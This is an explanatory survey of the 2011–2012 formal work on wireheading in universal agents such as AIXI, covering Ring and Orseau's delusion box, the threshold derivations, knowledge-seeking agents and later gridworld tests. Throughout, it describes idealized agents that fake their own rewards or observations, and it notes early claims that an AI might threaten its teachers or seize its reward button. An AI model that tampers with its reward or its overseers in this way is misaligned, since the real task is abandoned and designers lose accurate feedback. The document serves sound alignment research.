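# Wireheading in universal agents: the formal results of 2011–2012 and what followed from them

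## Universal agents, reward and wireheading

In the theory of artificial intelligence, wireheading means getting high reward by manipulating the signal or mechanism that measures success, instead of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows a clean floor can earn the same points by cleaning the floor or by hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. In 2011 and 2012, a handful of researchers analyzed this problem mathematically, working out what an idealized learning agent would do if it could control its own inputs, code or memory. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argued that a reward maximizer would feed itself perfect rewards through a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard proposed agents whose goals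 do not depend on a reward signal.

A universal agent is an idealized agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### Actions, observations and reward

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far.

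In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) represents the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and the environment writes its observations on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape, so the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's reasoning. Real robots lack this protection, and much of the work of 2011 and 2012 removed it from the model.

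For a reinforcement learner, each observation $o_t$ consists of a reward $r_t$, which is a number (between 0 and 1 in Ring and Orseau's version), and the remaining information $\tilde o_t$, such as a camera image. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter has the agent learn from the environment and not the reverse because humans will eventually be that environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. But in the formalism the reward is just another output of the environment, and the agent's actions change what the environment outputs. The formalism does not distinguish the changes that the designers intended from the ones they didn't.

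An agent can have goals other than reward. In general, it has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history $h$. A reinforcement learner's utility is its latest reward, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, where $|h|$ is the length of the history in steps. An agent with a one-off goal could have utility 1 at the step where its observations meet the goal and 0 at all others.

### How the agent picks an action

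The agent starts with a set $Q$ of programs, each of them a candidate for the true environment. Its prior, $\rho$, gives every program $q$ a weight before any experience comes in. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history as input, it outputs exactly the observations. One wrong output and the program is out for good. Write $Q_h$ for the programs still standing after history $h$, and $\rho(h)$ for their total weight:

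$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} \rho(q)$$

The agent learns only by discarding the programs that fail, and it never adjusts the weight of a surviving program. To predict whether an observation $o$ will follow an action $a$, it computes the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that output $o$. This share is the probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$.

The agent also needs a horizon function $w(t,k)$, which is the weight it gives at step $t$ to utility at step $k$. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has $w(t,k)=1$ when $k-t \le m$, for some constant $m$, and 0 after that, so it counts the next $m+1$ rewards equally and ignores the rest. Their goal-seeking agent uses $2^{t-k}$, which halves with every step of delay, so it favours reaching the goal early.

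Three formulas then define the agent's behaviour. The agent takes the action with the highest value:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

An action's value is the average value of the longer histories that could result, taken over all observations that might follow:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

A history's value is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

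The second and third formulas each refer to the other, moving one step further into the future each time, while $t$ stays fixed at the moment of decision.

The "max" in the third formula assumes that every later choice will be the best one by the agent's present standards. This holds only if the same agent, with the same goal, is still there to choose. The assumption is safe for an agent with a private tape, as in Hutter's model.

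AIXI is the reinforcement learner with the prior $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Hutter writes it as the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi), which gives AIXI its name. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealized chess computer that examines every combination of moves, except that AIXI also examines every way the universe might be.

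### An example with two environments

Suppose there are only two programs, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long, and the agent can go left or right.

| | Program A (3 bits) | Program B (5 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Share of the total | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward for left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward for right | 0 | 1 |

If the agent counts only the next reward ($m=0$), it goes left, because left is worth 0.4 and right is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

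Now suppose the agent counts three rewards ($m=2$). If it goes right first, then with probability 0.2 it receives a reward of 1, rules out program A, and goes right twice more for a total of 3. With probability 0.8 it receives 0, rules out program B, and goes left twice for a total of 0.8. The value of going right first is therefore 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24. Going left first gives 0.4 under either program, so the agent learns nothing. With two steps remaining, left is again the better choice (0.8 against 0.72), for a total of 1.2. The agent therefore explores by going right, even without an exploration bonus, because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

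The short-sighted agent makes the same calculation at every step and never learns what choosing right would do. This matters because much of the later work relies on the claim that a learning agent converges to one that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau pair each learning agent with a non-learning variant that knows the true environment, and they "expect" the learner to converge to that variant in the long run. They do not prove it, and Orseau had shown in 2010 that even AIXI can stop exploring in some environments. A result that covers only the variant with full knowledge therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the learner.

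The same table can describe wireheading if left stands for honest work and right for an attempt to short-circuit the wire that carries the reward. If program A is true, the wire is out of reach and the attempt earns nothing. If B is true, the attempt succeeds. The numbers stay the same, so the agent that looks three steps ahead tries to short-circuit the wire.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build

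No computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it "only asymptotically computable", and even his restricted version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and computation time $t$, needs time of the order $t \cdot 2^l$ per step. He counts as one of the key insights the separation of how much experience an agent needs, which the theory addresses, from how much calculation it needs, which the theory leaves aside. He points out that unlimited computing power would not solve the problem of intelligence. It would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car, because it is hard even to say exactly what the driving problem is.

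Idealized agents such as AIXI also help isolate the cause of wireheading. A real robot might tamper with its sensors because of a bug, a poor model of the world or too little planning. AIXI's behavior still depends on its prior and horizon, but limited ability cannot explain any tampering, so the goal is the natural place to look for the cause. Ring and Orseau justify studying incomputable agents in a footnote, saying that only such agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy and that this guarantee helps in discussing the theoretical limits of computable ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues that "future AI" is an informal concept, and that all analysis of how to make it safe is hand-waving unless a well-defined algorithm takes its place.

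None of this makes AIXI a good model of a useful machine. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard cites Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. He adds that many agents do better on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

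### The word, and the claims before 2011

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction, which drew on an experiment on rats. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains would work for electric current. The research began with a chance observation, according to *James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences. Olds was using a hand-held button to give quarter-second bursts of current to a rat loose in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Tests followed in a Skinner box, a chamber for experiments on reward learning.

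The idea takes its name from Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), in which a man starves to death while a device plugged into his head stimulates the pleasure centre of his brain. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives the probable source of *wirehead* as science-fiction slang for an "electrical-brain-stimulation addict". In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser compares artificial agents to Olds and Milner's rats. The comparison is loose, because experimenters put the wire into the rat, whereas an artificial agent would have to find the wire itself and work out what it does.

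Hutter wrote in 2003, years before the formal work, that intelligent agents may raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. If no such humans are around, for example where the reward serves the agent's own survival, "AIXI may directly hack into its reward feedback". In the next sentence he adds that AIXI "will probably resist", since hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, just as most humans stay away from hard drugs. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) repeats the passage, which people sometimes cite as an admission that AIXI would hack its feedback, despite this qualification.

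Hutter's argument depends entirely on tampering killing the agent soon enough, and nothing in the definition of AIXI guarantees that it will. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.4 per step over a horizon of 100 steps, 40 in total, and a hacked reward channel yields 1 per step. If hacking kills the agent after 30 steps, it yields only 30, and Hutter is right. If the agent survives for more than 40 steps, hacking yields more than honest work. Hutter seems to have become less sure of the argument. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he answers the question of whether AIXI would take drugs with "Likely no", again because of death, and then refers the reader to Ring and Orseau's paper.

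Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also gets credit for an early informal argument that AIXI would seize its reward, supposedly made on the SL4 mailing list in 2005. This attribution is less well supported than Hutter's printed remark. Yudkowsky's SL4 messages from the years just before and after 2005 address a broader problem. In an October 2004 message, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, he responded to a correspondent's complaint about a problem with goals "inherited from AIXI" and said that it summed up the entire problem of Friendly AI (his term for AI with benevolent goals). He later claimed that Hutter had come to accept, after discussions with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions.

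In a second exchange, Yudkowsky (2006, *Two draft papers*) defended his right to raise a problem "general to supervised learning and reinforcement" against Hibbard's plans for safe AI. Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied that Yudkowsky had relied on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. The complaint was fair at the time, because demonstrating a general problem requires a general agent and an argument from its definition, and nobody had yet written down such an argument for reward tampering. Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that rational systems would protect their goals from change was also informal.

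### The papers of 2011 and 2012

Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* was circulating by April 2011. Tyler (2011) posted a link to it in an online discussion group, where one reader complained that Dewey had ignored the whole field of reinforcement learning but agreed with his appendix, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". The paper appeared that summer in the proceedings of AGI 2011, the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August.

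The same volume opens with two papers by Orseau, then at AgroParisTech, and Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, where Hutter had written his 2003 text. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* lets the agent change its own code and lets the environment read that code. The delusion-box paper also lets the agent control its inputs and lets the environment rewrite the code. The pair won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for 2011.

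Two more papers by Orseau and Ring followed at AGI 2012 in Oxford. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* defined a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* examined what happens when the environment can alter the agent's record of its own history. Orseau and Ring received the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea at that conference. Hibbard had by then accepted that reward maximizers have a general problem, and he tried to solve it in *Model-based Utility Functions*, published the same year in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*.

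## The delusion box: agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau use a simple robot to show how easily a goal can go wrong. If the robot is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it will soon find that driving in circles earns the most reward. Its designers could fix this by choosing a better reward, such as one for reaching new places. The delusion box models a shortcut that no better reward would remove, because it lets the agent control the channel that carries every reward.

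### The construction

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts, an inner environment, where the intended task lies, and the box. At step $t$ the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$. This goes into the box, which applies a function $d_t$ and passes the result to the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes the function that the box applies to its observations. Each action has two components, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run at that step and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged.

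For a cleaning robot, $a^e_t$ would drive the wheels and the brush, while $d_t$ might replace the camera image with an image of a clean floor. A photograph hung in front of the camera is a crude delusion box that always returns the same image.

The inner environment cannot read the program that the agent sends to the delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume this for simplicity, and to emphasize how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The agent also doesn't give up an action to use the box, since it sends a program and an ordinary action at the same step. A real cleaning robot would have to stop sweeping to hang a photograph in front of its camera.

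The box and the inner environment together form one global environment, which for the agent is just another program in the set $Q$. The definition of the agent and the decision rule from the previous section therefore stay the same. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two components, and has to learn this as it learns what any other action does. The remaining question is which program the agent will send to the box once it knows what the programs do.

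Later work often uses a narrower version of the delusion box. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the box's function acts only on the reward and is part of the state of the world. The agent tampers with its reward by bringing about a state in which the function is no longer the identity.

### Three agents

| Agent | Utility at each step | Horizon |
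|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m+1$ steps count equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | The weight halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m+1$ steps count equally |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, so its utility over its whole life adds up to at most 1. Its utility function is $u(h) = g(o_1, \ldots, o_{|h|})$, which takes in the observations and ignores the actions. (Dewey's proposal, which comes later, lets the utility function see the actions too.)

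The prediction-seeker guesses the observation that its surviving programs make most likely, $\hat o_t = \arg\max_{o} \rho(o \mid h)$, and scores when the guess is correct. Ring and Orseau make an exception for its non-learning variant, which chooses its actions with full knowledge of the environment but still has to predict with $\rho$. Otherwise it would predict every observation correctly whatever it did, and would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

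They argue that all three agents use the box and that a fourth, which seeks knowledge, does not use it consistently. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says the arguments for the three agents are "not complete proofs though they are written formally".

### The reinforcement learner

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement learner will use the box to maximize its utility. It needs only a very short program, which replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged.

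Whether the agent sends this program depends on $P(DB)$, its credence that a box exists to run the program. The reward per step that the agent expects without using the box is $\bar r$. All values below are averages per step.

Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent receives 1. If it doesn't, the agent receives at least 0, because no reward is lower than that. So

$$v(\text{yes}) \ge P(DB) \cdot 1 + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 0 = P(DB)$$

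Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent receives $\bar r$. If it doesn't, the agent receives at most 1, because no reward is higher than that. So

$$v(\text{no}) \le P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r)$$

Using the box is certainly better once the lower bound on "yes" exceeds the upper bound on "no":

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

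(Ring and Orseau write the two bounds as strict inequalities. Hibbard writes them as above, which also covers a failed attempt that earns exactly 0. The threshold is the same.)

If honest work yields a reward of $\bar r = 0.6$, the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. It is 0.5 at $\bar r = 0$ and about 0.91 at $\bar r = 0.9$. At $\bar r = 1$ it reaches 1, and the agent has no reason to cheat.

The agent will use the box by the time its credence reaches this threshold, and usually much earlier. Both bounds are as unfavourable to the box as possible, since they assume that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent switches earlier if, for example, honest work earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists and a failed attempt still earns 0.5, because the robot loses only a little cleaning time. With $P(DB) = 0.3$, trying the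 box is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, against 0.6 for honest work, so the agent tries the box although its credence is less than half of 0.71. The switching point in this example is 0.2, where both options are worth 0.6.

Even 0.2 is too high for an agent that can try the box once and go back to work if nothing happens. Say it counts 100 steps, honest work pays 0.6 per step, and a failed attempt costs it the whole reward for one step. If the attempt succeeds, the agent collects 100. If it fails, the agent collects 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. Honest work from the beginning is worth 60, so the attempt pays off as soon as

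$$100\,P(DB) + 59.4\,(1 - P(DB)) > 60$$

which holds for any credence above roughly 1.5 percent. This is the effect that made the far-sighted agent in the earlier two-program example go right. It depends on a failed attempt doing no lasting harm, and the agents here are immortal (agents that can lose their own code come later).

Once the box is running, nothing the agent does in the inner environment affects its reward. Every ordinary action is then worth the same, so the agent's tie-breaking rule picks the one that comes first alphabetically. The cleaning robot therefore stops cleaning, even though it could continue and still receive perfect rewards.

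None of this depends on the details of AIXI. Hibbard points out that the argument works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box either. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring it more utility. Requiring this proof would not stop the agent, because using the box does increase utility as the agent's designers defined it.

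### How the agent comes to believe in the box

The derivation shows what the agent does once $P(DB)$ is high enough, but not that $P(DB)$ will become high enough. In another footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its credence is "as high as needed". They cite Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* for this way of arguing. The citation is slightly awkward because that paper shows that AIXI can stop exploring, and an agent that stops too early may never find the box.

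I think the assumption matters more than its place in a footnote suggests.

 

As long as the agent leaves the identity function in place, a world with a box and an otherwise identical world without one produce exactly the same observations. Neither of the programs that model these worlds makes a wrong prediction, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. To change that ratio, the agent needs either indirect evidence, such as a diagram of its own wiring, or direct evidence from using the box to alter its observations at least once.

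The calculation with 100 steps closes part of this gap, since a far-sighted agent will run the trial even at a very low credence. But some priors still keep an agent from exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that comes with browser software for running small approximations of universal agents, includes an agent that starts out almost certain that the squares next to it are traps. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 per step by waiting in the corner. The grid contains no traps, yet the agent waits in the corner for the entire run, so it would not find a delusion box either.

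The same thesis demonstrates wireheading in a small maze, where an agent searches for a dispenser that gives rewards. One tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser normally until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it no longer favors useful actions, since every action yields the maximum reward.

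The agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore makes the same assumption as the footnote, and with $10^{16}$ points at stake, almost any credence in the tile's effect would have been enough to send the agent there. The demonstration confirms that the planning rule leads to the tile, but it doesn't test whether a learner would discover what the tile does.

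A delusion box would be a harder test if it were part of the environment's physics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems, notes that a delusion box is easy to attach to any reinforcement learning environment, but suggests that environments where the box is a natural part of the dynamics would be more valuable. In its example, a detailed physics simulation, the agent could alter the light waves around it and so distort what it sees.

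### The goal-seeker

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeker will also use the box. It has no reward to inflate and can score only once, but the box lets it score sooner.

Let $o^+$ be the shortest string of observations that would meet the goal, and $|o^+|$ its length. The box can output this string one observation at a time. Let $l$ be the number of steps that the agent would need to meet the goal honestly. Since utility loses half its weight with every step of delay,

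$$v(\text{yes}) \ge P(DB) \cdot 2^{-|o^+|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\text{no}) \le 2^{-l}$$

and the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{|o^+| - l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see three numbered signs in order, which takes the agent ten steps by walking past them but only three with the box. The threshold is then $2^{-7}$, or 1/128, so a credence of 1 percent is enough. Each additional step of walking halves the threshold. If the inner environment contains no such signs, the agent cannot achieve the goal without the box, and any credence above zero is enough.

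The argument fails when the box saves no time. If the agent could walk past the three signs in three steps, the threshold would be 1. Ring and Orseau therefore call the condition easy to satisfy once the faked string takes fewer steps than reaching the goal without the box, as it does for most goals that take any work.

The threshold is again sufficient but not necessary, because it leaves out the value of what the agent can still do after a failed attempt, such as walking past the signs.

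### The prediction-seeker

Statement 3 is the same claim about the prediction-seeker, but its argument is less direct because it relies on a limit on how many wrong predictions the agent can make.

The agent always guesses the likeliest observation. If a different one arrives, the programs that predicted it held at most half of the surviving weight. All the other programs drop out, so every error at least halves the surviving weight. That weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below $\rho(q)$, the weight of the true program $q$, which never drops out. The agent therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/\rho(q))$ errors in its lifetime. If the true program is 20 bits long and the agent uses AIXI's prior, the limit is 20 errors.

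Ring and Orseau take this limit from Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), which proves a closely related result for sequences that follow a fixed rule. The predictor's shortfall at each step is one minus the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next. The sum of these shortfalls over all time is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true sequence.

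Let $Q_B$ be the set of all programs that contain a delusion box, including the true program, and suppose their combined prior weight is 1/16. If the agent tells the box to output the same observation at every step, all the programs in $Q_B$ agree on what comes next, even if their inner environments differ. None of them is eliminated, so the surviving weight never falls below 1/16 and the agent makes at most 4 errors. If it watches the inner environment instead, it may make up to 20. As Ring and Orseau put it, converging to the set takes fewer errors than converging to the one true program in it. They argue that once programs with a box hold more than half of the surviving weight, the agent will immediately switch to a predictable sequence.

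This is the weakest of the three arguments. It compares two upper limits, and an agent with a limit of 20 errors might learn its environment after 2. The benefit is also finite. Once an agent has identified the true program, it predicts the inner environment perfectly, and the box can no longer improve its predictions.

In a simple world, then, the prediction-seeker has little reason to use the box and may soon have none. In a world whose shortest description runs to billions of bits, it would keep making errors for any practical length of time, and using the box would prevent nearly all of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues only that the box's output is more predictable than the environment's, which is enough for the complicated case.

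### Which agents blind themselves

The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still see the world, because reward is only one component of its observation and the box can overwrite it while leaving the camera image unchanged. The other two agents are scored on the observations themselves, so they have to replace what they see to use the box.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's behaviour to human drug use, but add that the agent, unlike a human, keeps its ability to reason and receive information. They consider the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker more like humans in this respect. LessWrong's *delusion box* entry says the box reduces the information an agent's inputs give it about its environment. This is accurate for the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, but the reinforcement learner need only stop observing its true reward.

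The difference matters only when something in the environment can damage the agent. An immortal reinforcement learner with a working delusion box no longer needs to observe its environment.

The goal-seeker may be blind to the real observations only briefly. In the example with the signs, this lasts three steps, after which the agent has collected all the utility it can ever get. The prediction-seeker has to stay blind for as long as it uses the box, because it might fail to predict any part of the real observation that it lets through.

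## The knowledge-seeking agent, which avoids the box

The goal of the fourth agent is to learn about its environment. A universal agent learns by discarding programs, so Ring and Orseau define the agent's utility as minus the total weight of the programs that survive:

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

(This gives values between −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. Adding 1 would fix the range without changing any of the agent's choices.)

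The horizon function is $w(t,k) = 1$ when $k - t = m$ and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore judges a plan only by how much weight is left $m$ steps ahead, regardless of when programs drop out before then. Under AIXI's prior, short programs hold most of the weight, so the agent gains most by ruling them out. Ring and Orseau describe this as maximizing the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent knows, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that still fits its history.

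### An example with four programs

Suppose a robot points its camera at an unfamiliar floor, and four programs are consistent with its history. Three of them contain a delusion box. The robot can *look*, which leaves the box alone, or *write*, which makes the box output a picture of stripes.

| Program | Weight | Camera image after *look* | Camera image after *write* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: box, clean floor | 1/4 | Clean | Stripes |
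| B: box, dusty floor | 1/8 | Dusty | Stripes |
| C: box, wet floor | 1/16 | Wet | Stripes |
| D: no box, clean floor | 1/16 | Clean | Clean |

The surviving weight is 0.5. To value an action, the agent multiplies the probability of each image by the weight that would survive it, and adds the products. For *look*, this is 5/8 × 5/16 + 1/4 × 1/8 + 1/8 × 1/16, or about 0.23. For *write*, it is 7/8 × 7/16 + 1/8 × 1/16, or about 0.39. The agent prefers the lower value, so if it judges only the next step ($m=0$), it looks.

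If the image shows a clean floor, programs A and D remain. Looking again can't distinguish them, but writing stripes can, so the agent now uses the box as an experiment. If stripes appear, only A is left. An agent that had started with *write* and seen stripes would still have A, B and C, and could write stripes forever without eliminating any of them.

A longer horizon can keep the agent from ever finding out whether there is a box. With $m=1$, an agent that has seen a clean floor can write now and look later, or look now and write later. Both plans leave the same weight at the step that counts. The alphabetical tie-breaking rule picks *look*. The step that counts then moves one further into the future and the same tie comes up again, so the agent keeps looking. This should be rare in a richer world, where the agent could use the step to learn something else instead of waiting.

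### Statement 4

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. The argument reverses the one for the prediction-seeker. If the agent always uses the box, it sees only output it wrote itself, which can't distinguish between the programs in $Q_B$, the set of programs with a box. The weight of the surviving programs therefore stops falling at $\rho(Q_B)$. If the agent watches the inner environment instead, that weight can fall towards $\rho(q_b)$, the weight of the one true program. With the numbers from the previous section, these limits are 1/16 and $2^{-20}$, about one millionth.

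The word "consistently" allows for experiments such as the one with the stripes. "Optimal" refers to the non-learning variant, which knows the true environment. This variant uses the true program to predict its observations, but its utility still counts weights under the original prior. It is like a teacher who knows the answer and picks the demonstrations that would teach a beginner most.

The argument also applies only when the box's output hides the inner environment. If the agent has the box swap black and white in every image, it knows about the swap, so it can undo it and learn exactly as much as before. It could use the box this way at every step without losing anything.

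In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He was "not 100% sure", but thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. His explanation assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power. A real robot could have the box display digits it couldn't predict, such as those of a long calculation it had never carried out.

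### Deterministic worlds and noisy ones

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents the knowledge-seeking agent as a model of intelligence halfway between Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI. Unlike AIXI, the agent doesn't need a "teacher" to define its rewards. The 2014 journal version adds that needing a teacher arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

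Orseau proved that the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value of its actions, measured by its own goal, converges to the best achievable value. AIXI has no such guarantee for its rewards. Ring and Orseau expected, but did not prove, that their conclusions about the optimal agent would carry over to the learner. Orseau's proof supports that expectation, but only for those horizon functions and only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same observations.

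The agent fails in a noisy world. Suppose a television shows static, with 1,000 equally likely patterns. Programs for this world have to output probabilities, and $\rho(h)$ becomes the probability of the whole history. Each glance at the screen divides it by 1,000, even though the agent learns nothing about which program is true. An experiment that shows which of two equally weighted programs is true divides it only by 2, and works only once. The agent therefore prefers the television. In the interview, Orseau said that it might stare at the screen forever and that one could well call this "self-delusion".

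The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need the delusion box, because the box applies a known function to each observation, and such a function can't make the observation less predictable.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found another failure, which involves environments that may end. They study a close variant with utility $-\log \rho(h)$, the entropy-seeking agent. In their example, two equally likely environments differ only in how they respond to action α. After α, both environments continue with probability 0.1, and then one shows 0 and the other shows 1. After β, both continue with probability 0.5 and then show 0. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking α, but it assigns α a value of 0.432 and β a value of 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1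 removes this error, but it doesn't help with the television.

### Rewarding information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the utility function to deal with noise. Their agent, KL-KSA, values a drop in its own uncertainty about which environment is true:

$$u(h_t) = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{t-1}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the agent's credences in the candidate environments after step $t$, and $\mathrm{Ent}$ is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule, so an environment gains credence when it gave the latest observation a higher probability than the others did. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The expected drop in uncertainty can be written in terms of it.)

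An agent that gives two environments credence 0.5 each has 1 bit of uncertainty. If each pattern on the television is equally likely in both environments, a glance at the screen leaves the credences unchanged and is worth 0. Suppose the agent can also toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other. After one head, the credences are 0.9 and 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the toss was worth 0.53 bits. Further tosses are worth less on average as the agent becomes sure which environment it is in.

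Orseau and colleagues show that the knowledge-seeking agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter contrast it with an ordinary Bayesian agent, which learns the value of its own policy but generally does not learn what other actions would have led to.

The 2013 agent also avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose goal was to predict all its possible futures could jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because its predictions would then be perfect, even though it would learn nothing more. In the interview, Orseau describes this as a possible kind of self-delusion and says that the knowledge-seeking agent gives such actions no value.

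The idea of maximizing information gain predates KL-KSA. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) groups KL-KSA with an agent that Storck and colleagues described in 1995.

### Tests in a gridworld

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared three knowledge-seekers, Square-KSA (with utility $-\rho(h)$), Shannon-KSA (with utility $-\log \rho(h)$) and KL-KSA, in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. Each maze had one dispenser, which gave 100 points with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stood on it. The agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It planned six steps ahead, using 600 random simulations per decision. The score was the fraction of the maze the agent had explored, averaged over 50 runs.

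In the first version, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. There were at most 100 candidate environments, so the agent had at most about 6.6 bits to learn. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, but the payouts were still random. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed at the dispenser. They would have looked like reward maximizers to an observer, but they stayed for the unpredictability of the payouts (about 0.8 bits per step), not the points. KL-KSA wandered at random instead and explored marginally more.

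In the second version, the agent also had to learn the layout of the maze, and KL-KSA beat the other two by a considerable margin. In one illustrated run, it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and discovered more than 90 percent of the maze by step 440. In the same series of experiments, approximations of AIXI had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150.

Another practical problem with Shannon-KSA was that its utility, $-\log \rho(h)$, has no upper limit. The planner requires one, so the experimenters had to choose a limit arbitrarily.

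These results fit the theory of noise, though random payouts are a mild form of noise. The results don't test Statement 4, because none of the mazes contained a delusion box.

### Would such an agent be useful?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to artificial general intelligence, since it resists the delusion box better than the other agents and is interested in every part of its environment. The noise problem weakens this conclusion for the agent they defined, because the real world is noisy, but the conclusion applies better to KL-KSA.

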